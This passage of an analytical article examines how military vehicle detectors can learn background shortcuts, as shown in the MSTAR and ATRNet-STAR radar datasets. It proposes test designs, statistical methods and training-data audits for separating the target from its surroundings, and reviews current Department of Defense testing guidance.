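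The bias is widely recognised. The survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) lists it among MSTAR's major flaws. It also prompted Belloni, Balleri and colleagues to create a replacement dataset with no natural ground. They imaged 1.7-metre model tanks on a turntable, as described in *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR* (2017). By Liu and colleagues' count, more than half of the studies in the field still use MSTAR.

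### Forty vehicles in five scenes

Liu and colleagues built ATRNet-STAR to replace it. They flew a radar on a drone over 40 types of civilian vehicle, from small cars to trucks, at four depression angles. All 40 types appear in a city, at a factory and on sandstone, and 11 of them also appear in woodland and on bare soil. Because the same vehicles appear in several scenes, the ground should be only a weak clue to the type of vehicle.

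Shaya found that a network could still identify the correct vehicle in 63.3 per cent of images after an 80-by-80-pixel square around it was blacked out, compared with 2.5 per cent for guessing. This is probably because the vehicles rarely moved within a scene. Liu and colleagues say that time and cost kept them from repositioning the vehicles often, and their standard split assigns images to training and test at random. The network may therefore have trained on images of the same spot where a test vehicle stands, taken from a slightly different direction.

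A second split puts the two open scenes in the training set and the three cluttered ones in the test set. The first column of the table comes from held-out images of the training scenes.

| Visible part of the ATRNet-STAR image | Training scenes: accuracy (%) | New scenes: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 96.8 | 22.8 |
| Square around the vehicle | 94.7 | 30.8 |
| Background outside the square | 75.6 | 6.9 |

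On new scenes, the network's accuracy was 8 points higher with the outer background hidden, so that background was causing some of its errors. But accuracy still fell by 64 points with the outer background hidden, compared with 74 for whole images, so most of the loss has another cause. Part of it may be background inside the square, since the median box around a vehicle covers less than a third of the square's area. Buildings and trees can also change the image of the vehicle itself, either by blocking the radar pulses or by producing echoes that overlap the vehicle's. This overlap, called layover, occurs because radar places objects by distance, and the top of a tall tree can be as far from the aircraft as a vehicle in front of the tree.

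Pretraining on radar images did not reduce the reliance on background. Shaya repeated the tests with SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. With the vehicle hidden, it was 4 to 6 points more accurate on both datasets than the original network, which had been pretrained on photographs. The two networks' accuracy on whole images was practically the same, so a buyer who compared only the usual scores would not see this difference. On the new scenes, SARATR-X reached 16.8 per cent accuracy with whole images and 26.1 per cent with the square alone.

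### Detectors on new ground

Liu and colleagues also trained six detectors on the same data, which provides a rare public test of vehicle detectors on unfamiliar terrain. The table gives mAP at an IoU of 0.5. The last column shows results for detectors trained on images from one radar frequency band and tested on images from another, with the same four scenes in both sets.

| Detector | Mixed scenes | New scenes | New radar band |
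|---|---|---|---|
| CenterNet | 83.5 | 30.2 | 69.1 |
| YOLOv8 | 86.1 | 26.2 | 72.4 |
| YOLOv10 | 91.7 | 21.5 | 74.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 88.3 | 35.5 | 72.9 |
| DiffDet4SAR | 90.9 | 37.2 | 75.1 |
| SARATR-X | 95.5 | 20.4 | 87.5 |

The two detectors that performed best on mixed scenes performed worst on new ones, so anyone who chose a detector by testing on familiar scenes would have picked the wrong one for new scenes.

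The training set for new scenes was less than a third the size of the mixed one (19,584 images against 68,091), but this can explain only part of the drop. The detectors in the last column had 27,711 training images and did far better, although having the same vehicles in the same scenes helped them. New viewing directions lowered mAP about as much as new scenes did. When the training images showed the vehicles from only a sixth of the compass directions, mAP on the other directions was between 18 and 29.

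These scores don't measure how many vehicles the detectors missed. A box counts as correct only if its label is the right one of 40 vehicle types, so a detector that found every vehicle but confused similar trucks would also score badly. Each image is also a small cut-out around one vehicle, whereas an operational detector has to search large areas that are mostly empty.

### The viewing angle as a cue

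Recording conditions can give away the class, just as the ground can. In a further experiment by Shaya, networks were trained on 30 vehicle types at depression angles of 15 and 60 degrees, and on another ten types only at 15 degrees. At 60 degrees, they identified those ten types correctly in 9.0 per cent of the images. Networks trained on all 40 types only at 15 degrees reached 22.4 per cent.

Both sets of networks had the same number of training images per type. Using 60-degree views for half of the other 30 types' training images made the networks worse at recognising these ten types. The networks mistook the ten types for one of those 30 in 89.5 per cent of images, compared with the 75 per cent expected from random guessing. Shaya attributes this to the networks having learned to associate the steep view itself with the 30 types. A military developer could easily create the same situation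 by training on complete recordings of its own vehicles and only a few of an adversary's.

### Thermal images

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that surfaces emit, which depends mainly on their temperature and material. A tank that has just been driven has a hot engine deck, exhaust and running gear, and these warm patches form much of its pattern in the image. After a cold night with the engine off, the same tank may have almost none of them. Camouflage colours largely disappear if the paints emit infrared equally well.

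The background changes as well. Rock holds the day's heat longer than grass, so a vehicle can be brighter than its surroundings at one hour, darker at another and nearly invisible in between. This mostly affects visibility, but it could also create shortcuts. If a developer recorded the tanks in the evening after exercises and the trucks at midday in a car park, the ground's temperature would predict the label. Few if any public experiments seem to measure reliance on the background in thermal detectors, as the clutter studies do for radar, and tests of ordinary drone video over new terrain are also scarce.

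### What public data cannot show

No public result shows how far any fielded military detector relies on background. That depends on the ground shown in its training images, which armed forces and their suppliers rarely publish. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a developer removed the problem by recording each vehicle in dozens of places or repeated MSTAR's mistake on a larger scale.

Collecting better data is expensive because it means flying a radar over real vehicles. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* describes one substitute, which adds simulated radar images to some of MSTAR's real ones. Only part of it is public, and the rest is open to US government agencies and their contractors. The simulated ground is flat and empty, so it cannot represent varied terrain. There are also only a few reference photographs of the MSTAR vehicles, so researchers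 can't check whether a camera-based detector would rely on the same fields.

### The tank story

A popular story seems to fill this gap. In a common version, an army trains a neural network to find tanks in photographs, and it appears to work perfectly. Someone then notices that the photographs with tanks show sunny weather and the others cloudy weather, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of the tanks.

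Nobody has produced the network, the photographs or a report of the failure, and versions of the story differ on the details. *Detecting Tanks* notes that even the earliest known sources call the story a legend or possibly apocryphal, and that no member of the supposed project has come forward. Researchers did do work of this kind, including a 1964 paper by Kanal and Randall that may be the story's source.

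The computer scientist Edward Fredkin later said that the story came from him. At a meeting in Los Angeles in the 1960s, a speaker described a network that could tell which of two pictures contained tanks. Fredkin said that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy one, and suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright from dim. His objection was reasonable, but there is no record that anyone tested it, for example by showing the network tanks under cloud.

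The story therefore isn't evidence that a military network ever failed this way. Unlike the MSTAR experiments, it includes no accuracy figure to compare with chance and no control to rule out other explanations.

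## Why "terrain" and "target type" do not fix what a detector sees

A test that crossed target with weather would have answered Fredkin's objection to the tank network. A test plan that lists "terrain" and "target type" can sometimes deal with reliance on background in the same way, but it fails if the testers never cross the two factors, or if pictures with the same label differ in the cues that the detector uses.

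### Two detectors with the same score

Suppose that a developer's training pictures showed tanks on sand and trucks on grass. Testers then try two detectors trained on them, with these results (all the numbers are invented):

| Vehicles found (%) | Tank on sand | Truck on sand | Tank on grass | Truck on grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Detector B | 95 | 35 | 35 | 95 |

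Which detector looks better depends on how often each pairing occurs in the test:

| Trials in the test | A (%) | B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Three quarters familiar pairings | 80 | 80 |
| Equal numbers in all four cells | 80 | 65 |
| Familiar pairings only | 80 | 95 |

In the balanced test, B finds 65 per cent of the vehicles on sand and 65 per cent of those on grass. It also finds 65 per cent of the tanks and 65 per cent of the trucks. Both main effects are zero. With T = +1 for sand and V = +1 for tank, B's results are

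Y = 65 + 0·T + 0·V + 30·T·V

so the whole effect is the interaction. A summary that gave only the average for each terrain and each target would describe B as a mediocre detector that works equally well everywhere, although moving a tank from sand to grass costs it 60 points.

A third detector, trained on tanks on grass and trucks on sand, could have the same formula with −30 in place of +30. Apart from its effect on visibility, sand can make detection easier or harder for such detectors, depending on which vehicle is on it and what the training pictures showed.

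In *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, Lanus and Freeman (2025) describe a model that was trained to classify planes in real images of Southern California and did worse on images of Northern California. A model trained on the northern images did not do worse on the southern ones. The researchers point to the combinations of conditions in each set. The northern set covered 10 per cent more of the southern set's pairs of conditions than the southern set covered of the northern set's. The northern images could also have been harder to classify, because the second model may have done better on the southern images than on the northern ones.

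They measure this with combinatorial coverage, the share of all possible combinations that a dataset contains. The invented training set includes both vehicles and both terrains but only two of the four pairs, so its coverage of pairs is 0.5. A related measure, the share of the test set's pairs that are missing from training, is 0.5 for the balanced test and 0 for the test with only familiar pairings. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, used coverage to choose sets of handwritten digits to stress-test models. The models were less accurate on digits with combinations missing from the training set.

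Coverage can also miss the problem, because it measures only whether a combination is present. In the earlier example, 900 of 1,000 tank pictures and 100 of 1,000 truck pictures show sand. All four pairs are present, so coverage is complete, yet sand predicts the label 90 per cent of the time. Lanus and Freeman acknowledge that frequency matters and describe work on measuring it as preliminary.

Factorial designs are meant to detect interactions like detector B's. With ten independent runs in each cell, a balanced test would estimate B's interaction coefficient of 30 with a standard error of about 6, so an analyst who looked for the interaction would find it. DOT&E's design for land targets has more than 85 per cent power to detect each two-factor interaction.

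But a design can estimate interactions only between factors that it varies together, and terrain and target type are in separate designs. Conditions that neither design lists can cause the same problem. DataEval's *Dataset Bias and Coverage*, part of the documentation for a dataset-analysis toolkit, mentions target detectors that learn the sensor platform as a proxy for the class of target. If all the training footage of tanks came from one aircraft and all the footage of trucks from another, trucks could seem harder to detect in a test that used only the first aircraft.

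There is also a case for testing only familiar pairings, since they may be what the detector meets in the war. If the enemy keeps its tanks on sand, B is the better detector. If q is the share of encounters that are familiar pairings, B outperforms A when q is above 0.75, because 95q + 35(1 − q) then exceeds 80. But the tester has to forecast q, and an enemy who learned of B's weakness could move its tanks onto grass.

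### One label, many pictures

Filling all four cells equally would expose B, but the pictures within a cell can still differ greatly. "Woodland" might mean a pine plantation in snow, or a beech wood in June with the vehicle half in sunlight on a track. These scenes have different textures and colours, and a detector may have learned to associate one set with tanks and the other with empty scenes.

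The T-72, a Soviet-designed tank, is the same target type whether its paint is new, faded or the wrong colour for the season. Mud can hide the contours of its wheels, and damage can remove a side skirt. Camouflage nets break up the outline and add a leafy texture, while boxes and fuel drums on the hull add contours. Researchers disagree about whether ordinary networks rely more on texture or on local shape, but these changes alter both.

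Pose and size also affect detection. When Zlotnikov and colleagues rotated objects within their original photographs, keeping the object and scene the same, the five detectors missed 94 per cent more objects on average, and AP fell to 57 per cent of its original value. Moving objects without rotating them raised misses by only 16 per cent, on a slightly different set of photographs, so cutting and pasting can't explain most of the loss. Shrinking the objects raised misses by 106 per cent.

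The rotation result may overstate the problem for military systems, because everyday photographs rarely show a bus on its side. A detector trained on overhead images has examples of vehicles pointing in every direction. The effect of distance is harder to dismiss, since the same tank under the same trees takes up fewer pixels when the aircraft is farther away.

Every experiment averages over details that its factors leave out, and Fisher's fields weren't uniform either. Averaging works when the trials sample those details widely. Suppose that a detector's success rate differs between woodland sites with a standard deviation of b, and that single runs at one site vary with a standard deviation of w. For n runs divided equally among s randomly chosen sites, the standard error of the woodland average is

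SE = √(b²/s + w²/n)

More runs shrink only the second term. With b = 15 points and w = 43 points, which is roughly right for hit-or-miss results when the detector finds 70 per cent of vehicles, the formula gives:

| Runs | Sites | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | 17 |
| 240 | 1 | 15 |
| 24 | 8 | 10 |

Spreading the original 24 runs over eight sites helps more than doing ten times as many runs at one site. The formula assumes that the sites are a fair sample of the woodland that matters, but a test range chosen for convenience may not be representative. Results from wildlife cameras suggest that b can be large, since one network was more than 90 per cent accurate at some sites and 50 to 80 per cent at others.

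DOT&E's land design also has 24 runs per terrain, spread over about four structures, with six runs against most of them. Some structures were still to be chosen. If repeated runs against one building resemble each other, the 96 runs contain less information about terrain than 96 independent runs would. The labels are also imprecise. At the urban site, Orange Grove, two of the three named targets are a landing-system radar and a building for the gear that stops aircraft on a runway. Runs against either provide little information about a street of apartment blocks.

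The planners had practical reasons for this. An aircraft can make nine or more runs against the targets in one area but can't reach another area on the same flight. They also wanted to compare the new seeker with the old one on the same targets as far as possible. A few buildings may be enough for that comparison, because a building that is difficult for one seeker is likely to be difficult for the other. But they are a much weaker basis for predicting how the new seeker will do in the next town. The example seems to come from DOT&E's guidebook for test and evaluation master plans. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.100* (2024) cancelled version 3.1 of that guidebook, so the example may not reflect current plans.

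Turning the missing details into factors quickly multiplies the number of runs. Three paint schemes, two levels of mud, nets on or off, three arrangements of stowage, and damage or none give 72 versions of one tank. On four terrains that makes 288 cells, or 864 runs at three per cell. Testers can run only a fraction of the cells, but then they have to decide which details and interactions to give up measuring. Which ones matter depends on the detector, and its developer may not know either.

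New test data alone don't solve this problem. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests of systems that use AI, requires independent test data to have no instance in common with the training data. A new picture of the same tank on the same range would meet that wording. The manual also calls for some examples from outside the training distribution, but leaves testers to work out what counts as outside for a given detector.

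### No agreed scale for backgrounds

If testers could rank terrains by difficulty, they could test on only the easiest and the hardest and assume that the rest lie in between. But two studies mentioned earlier graded backgrounds by how well they suit an object, and their curves have different shapes.

| | Bersch and colleagues | Zlotnikov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Name the pasted object | Find the object and name it |
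| Scale | Distance between the object's class and the class originally in the scene | NPMI between the object's class and the type of scene |
| Source of the scale | Weights of ten classifiers | Another detector's output on 1.8 million photographs |
| Score | Share of top answers that are correct | AP, and misses at a confidence threshold of 0.25 |
| Point of comparison | Objects from the nearest classes, also pasted | The original photographs |
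| Result | Steady decline with distance | Best in the middle, worse at both ends |

The curves are compatible because the two scales measure different relationships. If a farmyard photograph originally contained a hen, a penguin would probably be near on the classifier scale, as another bird, and a tractor far away. By NPMI, the tractor suits the farmyard and the penguin doesn't. The two scales could therefore rank the two pictures in opposite orders.

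Unlike a ranking by distance, NPMI also has a meaningful zero (independence), and the detectors did best close to it. The middle of a distance ranking contains classes that are moderately unlike the original one, whether or not they appear in such a scene.

The tasks also differ, because a detector, unlike a classifier, can output nothing and has to place a box as well as choose a label. The pasted objects in the classifier study usually took up about half the width or height of the picture, whereas the detector study kept objects at their original sizes, many of which were much smaller. The scoring method affects the height of the curves more than their shape. Comparing pasted objects with untouched photographs includes the performance lost to pasting at every point on the scale, while comparing pasted objects with each other mostly removes that loss.

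Neither study used the other's scale, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the scale and how much from the task. But changing the scale alone can reverse a result, as Bersch and colleagues found using the same pictures and answers. Two of their alternative scales were based on features from the same network, DINOv2. On the scale based on class weights, accuracy fell by 10.2 points from the nearest classes to the farthest. On the scale based on the similarity of example photographs, accuracy dipped in the middle and was about 2 points higher for the farthest classes than for the nearest.

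How closely a scale agreed with the researchers' original scale didn't predict whether it would reproduce the decline. The photograph-based scale had a correlation of 0.43 with the original, and the one based on class weights had a correlation of only 0.24, yet only the second gave the same kind of curve. A tester could easily pick a plausible measure of how unusual a background is and rank the backgrounds in the wrong order for the detector being tested.

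The detector results depend on the scale too, even among measures of co-occurrence. The earlier invented set of 1,000 pictures, 50 of them with a tank, shows how once two more scenes are added:

| Scene | Pictures | With a tank | Share of all pictures (%) | NPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 100 | 20 | 2.0 | 0.35 |
| Woodland | 400 | 20 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Vehicle depot | 10 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.57 |

By plain frequency, desert and woodland are equally typical places for a tank, and the depot is the least typical. By NPMI, the depot is the most typical and woodland is neutral. When Zlotnikov and colleagues replaced NPMI with plain frequency, the peak in the middle disappeared, and AP instead rose steeply at the lowest frequencies and then levelled off. The curve was flat when they used their deliberately meaningless scale, based on the spelling of the scene names.

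The main curves agree at one end, where the least related pairings give poor results. The detector study also found this in unedited photographs. A tester could reasonably treat unusual pairings as harder on average, though accuracy recovered at the far end of some of the alternative scales.

The link between distance and accuracy is less reliable within a single place, such as a test range. For each of 260 scenes, Bersch and colleagues computed the rank correlation between distance and accuracy, which is −1 if accuracy always falls with distance and +1 if it always rises. The correlation was −0.5 or lower in 129 scenes, but above +0.5 in 25 others. In those 25 scenes, the objects rated least suitable on the scale were generally easier to recognise.

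Testers could also reasonably treat terrain as a set of named categories with no order, if they report only on the terrains they tested. But they would then have no basis for using results from desert and woodland to make claims about steppe, and no way to know whether they had included a hard case.

### What the conventional factors do well

Terrain and target type match the questions that commanders ask. A commander deciding whether to rely on a detector knows from a map that there are woods ahead, and perhaps from intelligence that the enemy has T-72s, but can't look up an NPMI value for the area. Results that use only measurements of pixels or training data would have to be translated into terms like terrain and target type before anyone could act on them.

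The factors also spread the trials across combinations of terrain and target type. Testers who recorded whatever encounters arose might get familiar pairings in three quarters of their trials and conclude that A and B are equally good. Filling the four cells equally exposes B's weakness. Terrain also affects visibility, cover and where vehicles can drive, which matter whether or not the detector has learned a shortcut. Testers also need a short list of factors because, as the National Academies point out, budgets and schedules often limit how far they can control conditions.

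There is some direct evidence that named conditions predict how models perform. Lanus and Freeman describe an experiment on satellite images with labelled aircraft, which used one test set containing every combination of the conditions under study. For each combination, the experimenters trained a new model without it, keeping the training set size and everything else constant. They then compared the model's results on test images with the missing combination to its results on the rest. Biome, hour of day and average image resolution affected both precision and recall. Season affected only recall, and maximum viewing angle affected neither.

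Biome is close to what testers mean by terrain, so this supports keeping terrain on the list. But the experiment measured the harm from leaving a condition out of training. A model trained on plenty of data from every biome might show little effect of biome. To use the result, testers would need to record the biomes in both the training and test data. The experiment also doesn't show how much performance varied between places within one biome.

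For some detectors, the conventional factors may be enough. Broad training can make the differences between sites small, as it seems to have done for MegaDetector at many wildlife sites, though not all. If developers record every vehicle on every terrain in equal numbers, terrain can't predict the type of vehicle, which removes the reason for B's behaviour. A test that also pairs every vehicle with every terrain can then confirm this.

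However, the crossing has to apply to the ground itself, not only to the terrain labels. In the radar set ATRNet-STAR, the labels "city" and "factory" were crossed with vehicle type, but the patches of ground probably were not, and most of the vehicles could still be identified from their surroundings. In MSTAR, a terrain label would have been useless because every vehicle stood on grassland.

### Evidence that would justify them for one system

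Testers can start with the training data. They would need a count of pictures for each pairing of target and terrain, and the number of separate sites and individual vehicles behind each count. A thousand pictures of one T-72 in one field are weak evidence about T-72s in fields. The Department of Defense manual requires program managers to give operational testers access to training data and its metadata. It suggests judging a test partly by how similar its data are to the training data, and by which interactions of features are present in the data compared with the operational environment. The manual gives these as examples, not as fixed thresholds.

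Balanced counts alone can't show that a detector ignores the background, so testers also need to examine its results. In a balanced test, the interaction between terrain and target should be close to zero, with an uncertainty narrow enough to rule out a loss that would matter in use. A "not significant" interaction in a small test doesn't meet that standard.

Results within each cell should also vary by only about as much as chance alone would produce. Suppose testers make 20 independent runs at each of eight woodland sites and the detector finds 70 per cent of the tanks overall. If all the sites were equally hard, their success rates would still differ by chance, with a standard deviation of about 10 points. A standard deviation near 10 would support treating "woodland" as one condition, although eight sites can't rule out moderate differences. A standard deviation of 20 would suggest that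 the sites differ in difficulty, with a standard deviation of about √(20² − 10²) = 17 points after removing chance variation. The same comparison between individual T-72s, with different paint and stowage, would show whether "T-72" describes the target well enough.

The most direct way to check whether "terrain" and "target type" describe test conditions well enough is to use them to predict results. Testers could take a detector's average result for each pairing of the two at some sites and use it to predict the results at other sites, with different vehicles of the same types. If the errors are no larger than chance variation between runs would produce, the two labels are adequate for that detector, whatever cues it uses. Larger errors would mean that something the labels leave out is affecting the results.

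This evidence applies to one trained model. The Department of Defense manual notes that retraining on the same inputs can produce a different model, and it requires test plans to state when and how often developers retrain. A retrained version could have the same average score but switch from B's pattern of results to A's, or the reverse.

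## Test designs that separate the target from its surroundings

To learn whether a detector depends on the ground around a tank, testers have to change either the tank or the ground and keep the other the same. They can do this in the field with real vehicles or on a computer with edited images. They can also look for the problem in the training data before testing. The table compares seven designs.

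| Design | What changes | What stays the same | Main expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move one vehicle between sites | Ground, light, nearby objects | The vehicle | Transport and range time |
| Use several new sites per terrain | The particular place | The terrain label | Access to more land |
| Repaint, net or load one vehicle | The vehicle's surface or outline | The site | Crew time |
| Swap the background digitally | Pixels outside the vehicle | Pixels of the vehicle | Clean cut-outs |
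| Take the vehicle away | Whether a vehicle is there | The site | A little extra filming |
| Suppress one cue | Texture, colour or shape | The rest of the image, roughly | Computing time |
| Audit the training data | Nothing | – | Access to the data |

### Moving one vehicle between sites

Driving the same T-72 from a heath to a quarry rules out differences between vehicles as the cause of any change in detection. The camera, distance, viewing angle and time of day should stay as similar as possible, since a change in camera placement alone greatly reduced accuracy in one of the wildlife studies. Testers can start a tank at one site and a truck at the other, then swap them, to avoid confounding the site with the weather.

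The truck also helps check whether the quarry hides vehicles better. If it does, the detector should miss more trucks there too. If the detector misses more tanks there but not more trucks, a learned association becomes more likely, although the tank's paint might match the rock.

Testers can also show the same footage to people, or to a second detector trained on different pictures. If either easily finds the tank where the first detector misses it, poor visibility probably doesn't explain the miss. Comparing two detectors resembles differential testing, which compares the outputs of similar systems and treats disagreements as possible faults. The Department of Defense manual on operational tests of AI lists differential testing among the methods that tests should build on. Human performance is useful for checking visibility, but not as a pass mark. The Department of Defense guidebook on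 developmental tests warns that a requirement such as "detects targets as well as humans" is ambiguous, because it could refer to the average person or the best one.

Moving the vehicle doesn't reveal which property of the quarry caused the loss, because the rock, the shadows and the parked machinery all change together.

### How many sites

Two sites also say little about heaths and quarries in general. The following numbers are an illustration. Suppose that a detector finds 80 per cent of tanks on average over all woodland sites, and that its success rate varies between sites with a standard deviation of 0.15. Each trial is a hit or a miss, so its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Differences between sites account for 0.15² = 0.0225 of this, and chance within a site for the other 0.1375. With m sites and n trials at each, the formula from the previous section gives the average a variance of

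0.15²/m + (0.16 − 0.15²)/(mn)

For one site with 100 trials, this is 0.0225 + 0.0014 = 0.0239, so the standard error is 0.155. The simple binomial formula, √(0.16/100), gives 0.040, which would be correct only if the 100 trials were independent samples of woodland. The last column below shows how many independent trials would give the same precision.

| Sites | Trials at each | Standard error | Equivalent independent trials |
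|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.155 | 7 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.077 | 27 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.060 | 44 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.050 | 64 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.040 | 100 |

The simple formula is right only in the last row, where every trial has its own site. A tester who applied it to the first row would report 80 per cent, plus or minus 8 points (two standard errors), but the uncertainty about woodland is nearly four times as large. The tester could not detect this mistake from the data, because results from one site contain no information about differences between sites.

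Testers can make the sites more representative by listing all the usable ones and drawing from the list at random. They should leave out any site where the developer filmed training images.

### Changing the vehicle at a fixed site

Testers can instead leave the tank where it is and change its paint, cover it with a net or load boxes onto the hull. Filming both versions at the same sites makes the comparison more precise, because anything that makes detection harder at a site affects both. With the numbers above, filming the bare tank ten times at each of ten sites and the netted tank ten times at each of ten other sites gives a standard error of about 0.085 for the difference. Filming both at the same ten sites reduces it to about 0.052, provided that the net has a similar effect everywhere. That assumption would fail if the net matched the foliage at one site but not at another, which testers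 would want to know.

Paint, nets and loads need separate runs because they affect different cues. One run could use a truck's paint scheme on another type of target, which would provide the kind of cue-conflict test that has mostly not been done on detectors. For radar, testers would change fittings and loads instead of paint.

Tests with a single repainted T-72 provide little information about other T-72s. Vehicles of one type differ from each other as sites do, so the same formula applies with vehicles in place of sites. A hundred runs with one tank may be only as informative as a handful of runs, each with a different tank.

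### Swapping the background

Swapping the background digitally changes the ground without changing the vehicle's pixels, which no field trial can do. The comparison needs a control for the effects of cutting and pasting, like the same-class backgrounds in ImageNet-9. For a tank, the control background should come from another picture of the same type of tank, so that it keeps any background features the detector associates with tanks.

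Even with this control, a pasted tank doesn't interact with its new surroundings. It raises no dust and leaves no tracks, and its shadow and the light on its sides come from the original scene. The control removes the average effect of these faults only if they are about equally bad on both kinds of background. But a tank filmed in harsh desert sun will look more out of place under trees than on another stretch of desert.

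### Taking the vehicle away

If a detector still reports a tank after testers cover it in the image, the surroundings are enough to trigger the report. But a black rectangle used as the cover is itself unfamiliar to the detector, as the masking tests on radar images showed. Filling the area with background instead may look more natural, but it can leave traces of the vehicle. Testers should therefore fill an equal area of empty ground in other images as a control.

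In a simpler field version, testers film the site before the tank arrives, while it is there and after it leaves. If the detector reports a tank before the tank arrives, it must be responding to the surroundings. If reports begin only after the tank has left, the likely cause is something it left behind, such as track marks.

This design measures one kind of false alarm. A detector could pass it and still miss tanks on unfamiliar ground, because it might need both a visible hull and familiar ground to report anything.

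### Suppressing one cue

Testers can apply filters that remove texture, colour or shape to any stored footage. As the dispute over ResNet-50 showed, one filter may degrade images more than another, so a tester can't safely rank how much a detector relies on each cue by how far its performance drops under each filter. Comparing two detectors under the same filter is safer, although a detector trained on blurred images has an advantage when the filter blurs them.

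The filters can also help decide which field trials to pay for. If a detector misses hardly any more tanks in greyscale than in colour, changing the colour of a real tank is probably a poor use of crew time, but a large increase in misses would justify it.

### Auditing the training data

An audit counts how often each target appears in each scene. DataEval, the dataset-analysis toolkit, measures the association between class labels and a recorded condition by normalised mutual information,

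NMI = I(Y; M) / min(H(Y), H(M))

where Y is the class, M is the condition, I is the information that each provides about the other, and H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of each by itself. A score of 0 means that class and condition are independent, and 1 means that one completely determines the other. In the earlier example with sand in 90 per cent of the tank pictures and 10 per cent of the truck pictures, class and sand each have an entropy of 1 bit. They share 0.53 bits, so the NMI is 0.53, and the audit reveals a link that combinatorial coverage missed.

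A low NMI can still matter. If 750 tank pictures and 250 truck pictures show sand, the NMI is only 0.19, but the rule "sand means tank" is right three times in four. DataEval also has an experimental check based on Cramér's V, another measure of association. By default, it flags a condition only if V is above 0.3 and the result is statistically significant. In a balanced example like this one, V is the difference between the shares of tank and truck pictures that show sand. If those shares were 64 and 36 per cent, V would be 0.28 and the check would not flag sand.

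The toolkit also measures how evenly the pictures cover the values of a condition, using the sum of squared shares. If 960 of 1,000 tank pictures come from one site and ten come from each of four others, the squared shares add up to 0.922. The inverse of that sum is 1.08, so the pictures have little more variety in site than if they all came from one.

DataEval's *Identify bias and correlations* notes that the analysis behind these scores won't be accurate if metadata are missing or wrong. If the terrain is recorded only as "grassland", without the specific patch of grass, an audit of MSTAR would find no association. NMI can also be too high by chance when there are few images or many possible values, as with a list of several hundred sites. A partial remedy for missing records is to group the images by the features that an existing network computes from them and look for conditions with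 few examples, though the groups then depend on what that network can distinguish.

Even a perfect audit of the training data shows only which shortcuts the detector could have learned, not which ones it uses. The audit is therefore most useful before the field trials, when testers can still choose their sites. If the training set contains 4,000 pictures of T-72s on sand and 30 in woodland, testers should try the T-72 in woodland first.

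### Misses for each target at each site

With any of these designs, testers should report missed detections for each pairing of target and site alongside the average detection rate. Suppose a detector misses 20 tanks in 100 trials, with ten trials at each of ten sites. Its average detection rate is 80 per cent whether it misses two tanks at every site or all ten at two sites and none at the other eight.

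The difference matters when a drone flies over the same ground more than once. In the first case, if passes are independent, the detector has a 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent, chance of missing a tank on three passes in a row. In the second, it may never find the fifth of the tanks that are at the two bad sites, however often the drone returns.

Separate results also let a commander recalculate the average for an enemy with a different mix of vehicles.

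This design leaves few trials for each pairing. With no misses in ten trials, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The report should therefore give miss counts, such as 0 of 10, and keep the average across pairings, which is less noisy. It should also state the detector's confidence threshold.

### What official guidance asks for

The Pentagon's manuals set requirements for testers, and its guidebooks explain how to meet them, according to a briefing by CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre. DOT&E's operational test manual, which took effect in December 2024, divides a model's data into four sets. Developers train the model on the first, tune it on the second and share the third with the testers. The fourth is the independent test set, which testers keep from the developers and maintain with the help of a "trusted agent" set up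 for the programme. This set should represent operational conditions and grow over time.

Under the manual, testers should also seek contracts that give them access to the training data, the model and the training methods. Test plans must describe how the test data relate to the training data, for example in origin and conditions covered. That would be hard to do without something like the audit. But the manual doesn't specify how many sites should represent a terrain, and its rule against shared instances still allows test pictures taken at the training sites.

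The developmental test guidebook, published in February 2025, describes the common practice of setting aside 10 to 30 per cent of the data for testing, and advises testers to verify that the parts are statistically similar. This advice suits a random split, but a split by site deliberately makes the parts less similar, and a tester who followed the advice literally might undo it.

Other parts of the guidebook support these designs. It says that checking whether data suit a mission includes checking how often categories and situations occur together, which is the purpose of the audit. It warns that representative data "may be counterproductive" when a system must work in rare but important cases, which is a reason to test a tank in unusual places more often than it would appear there. It also says that extending test results to other conditions depends on whether the system's decisions "are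 made for the right reasons", and moving a tank off its usual ground is one way to check this.

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and doesn't cover generative AI. It clearly covers an ordinary vehicle detector, but it may not cover a vision-language model that an operator asks to look for tanks.

The manual makes the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer responsible for issuing testing methods and best practices for AI. In October 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, listed automatic target recognition among the military uses of AI it had examined. It also found that the officer's organisation had workforce problems in supporting the responsible use of AI. As of February 2026, the office overseeing that work had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to *Pentagon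 AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

An earlier National Academies study for the Air Force, *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), recommends that the service appoint a champion for AI testing to focus on test designs that keep the core principles of systems engineering and add new elements for AI. Federal News Network reported that the study found the Air Force lacked the processes and infrastructure to test AI as rigorously as its other weapons. Testing each vehicle at each site follows the established principles, while background swaps and audits of training data are among the new elements.

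Official requirements may also have less force than when DOT&E wrote the manual. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by law (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*). In February, DOT&E's oversight list included only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route to the field (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*). By August, the office had removed all its public reports from its website, which drew protests in Congress (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). Outsiders will find it harder to learn whether any programme uses designs like these.

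### Range cost

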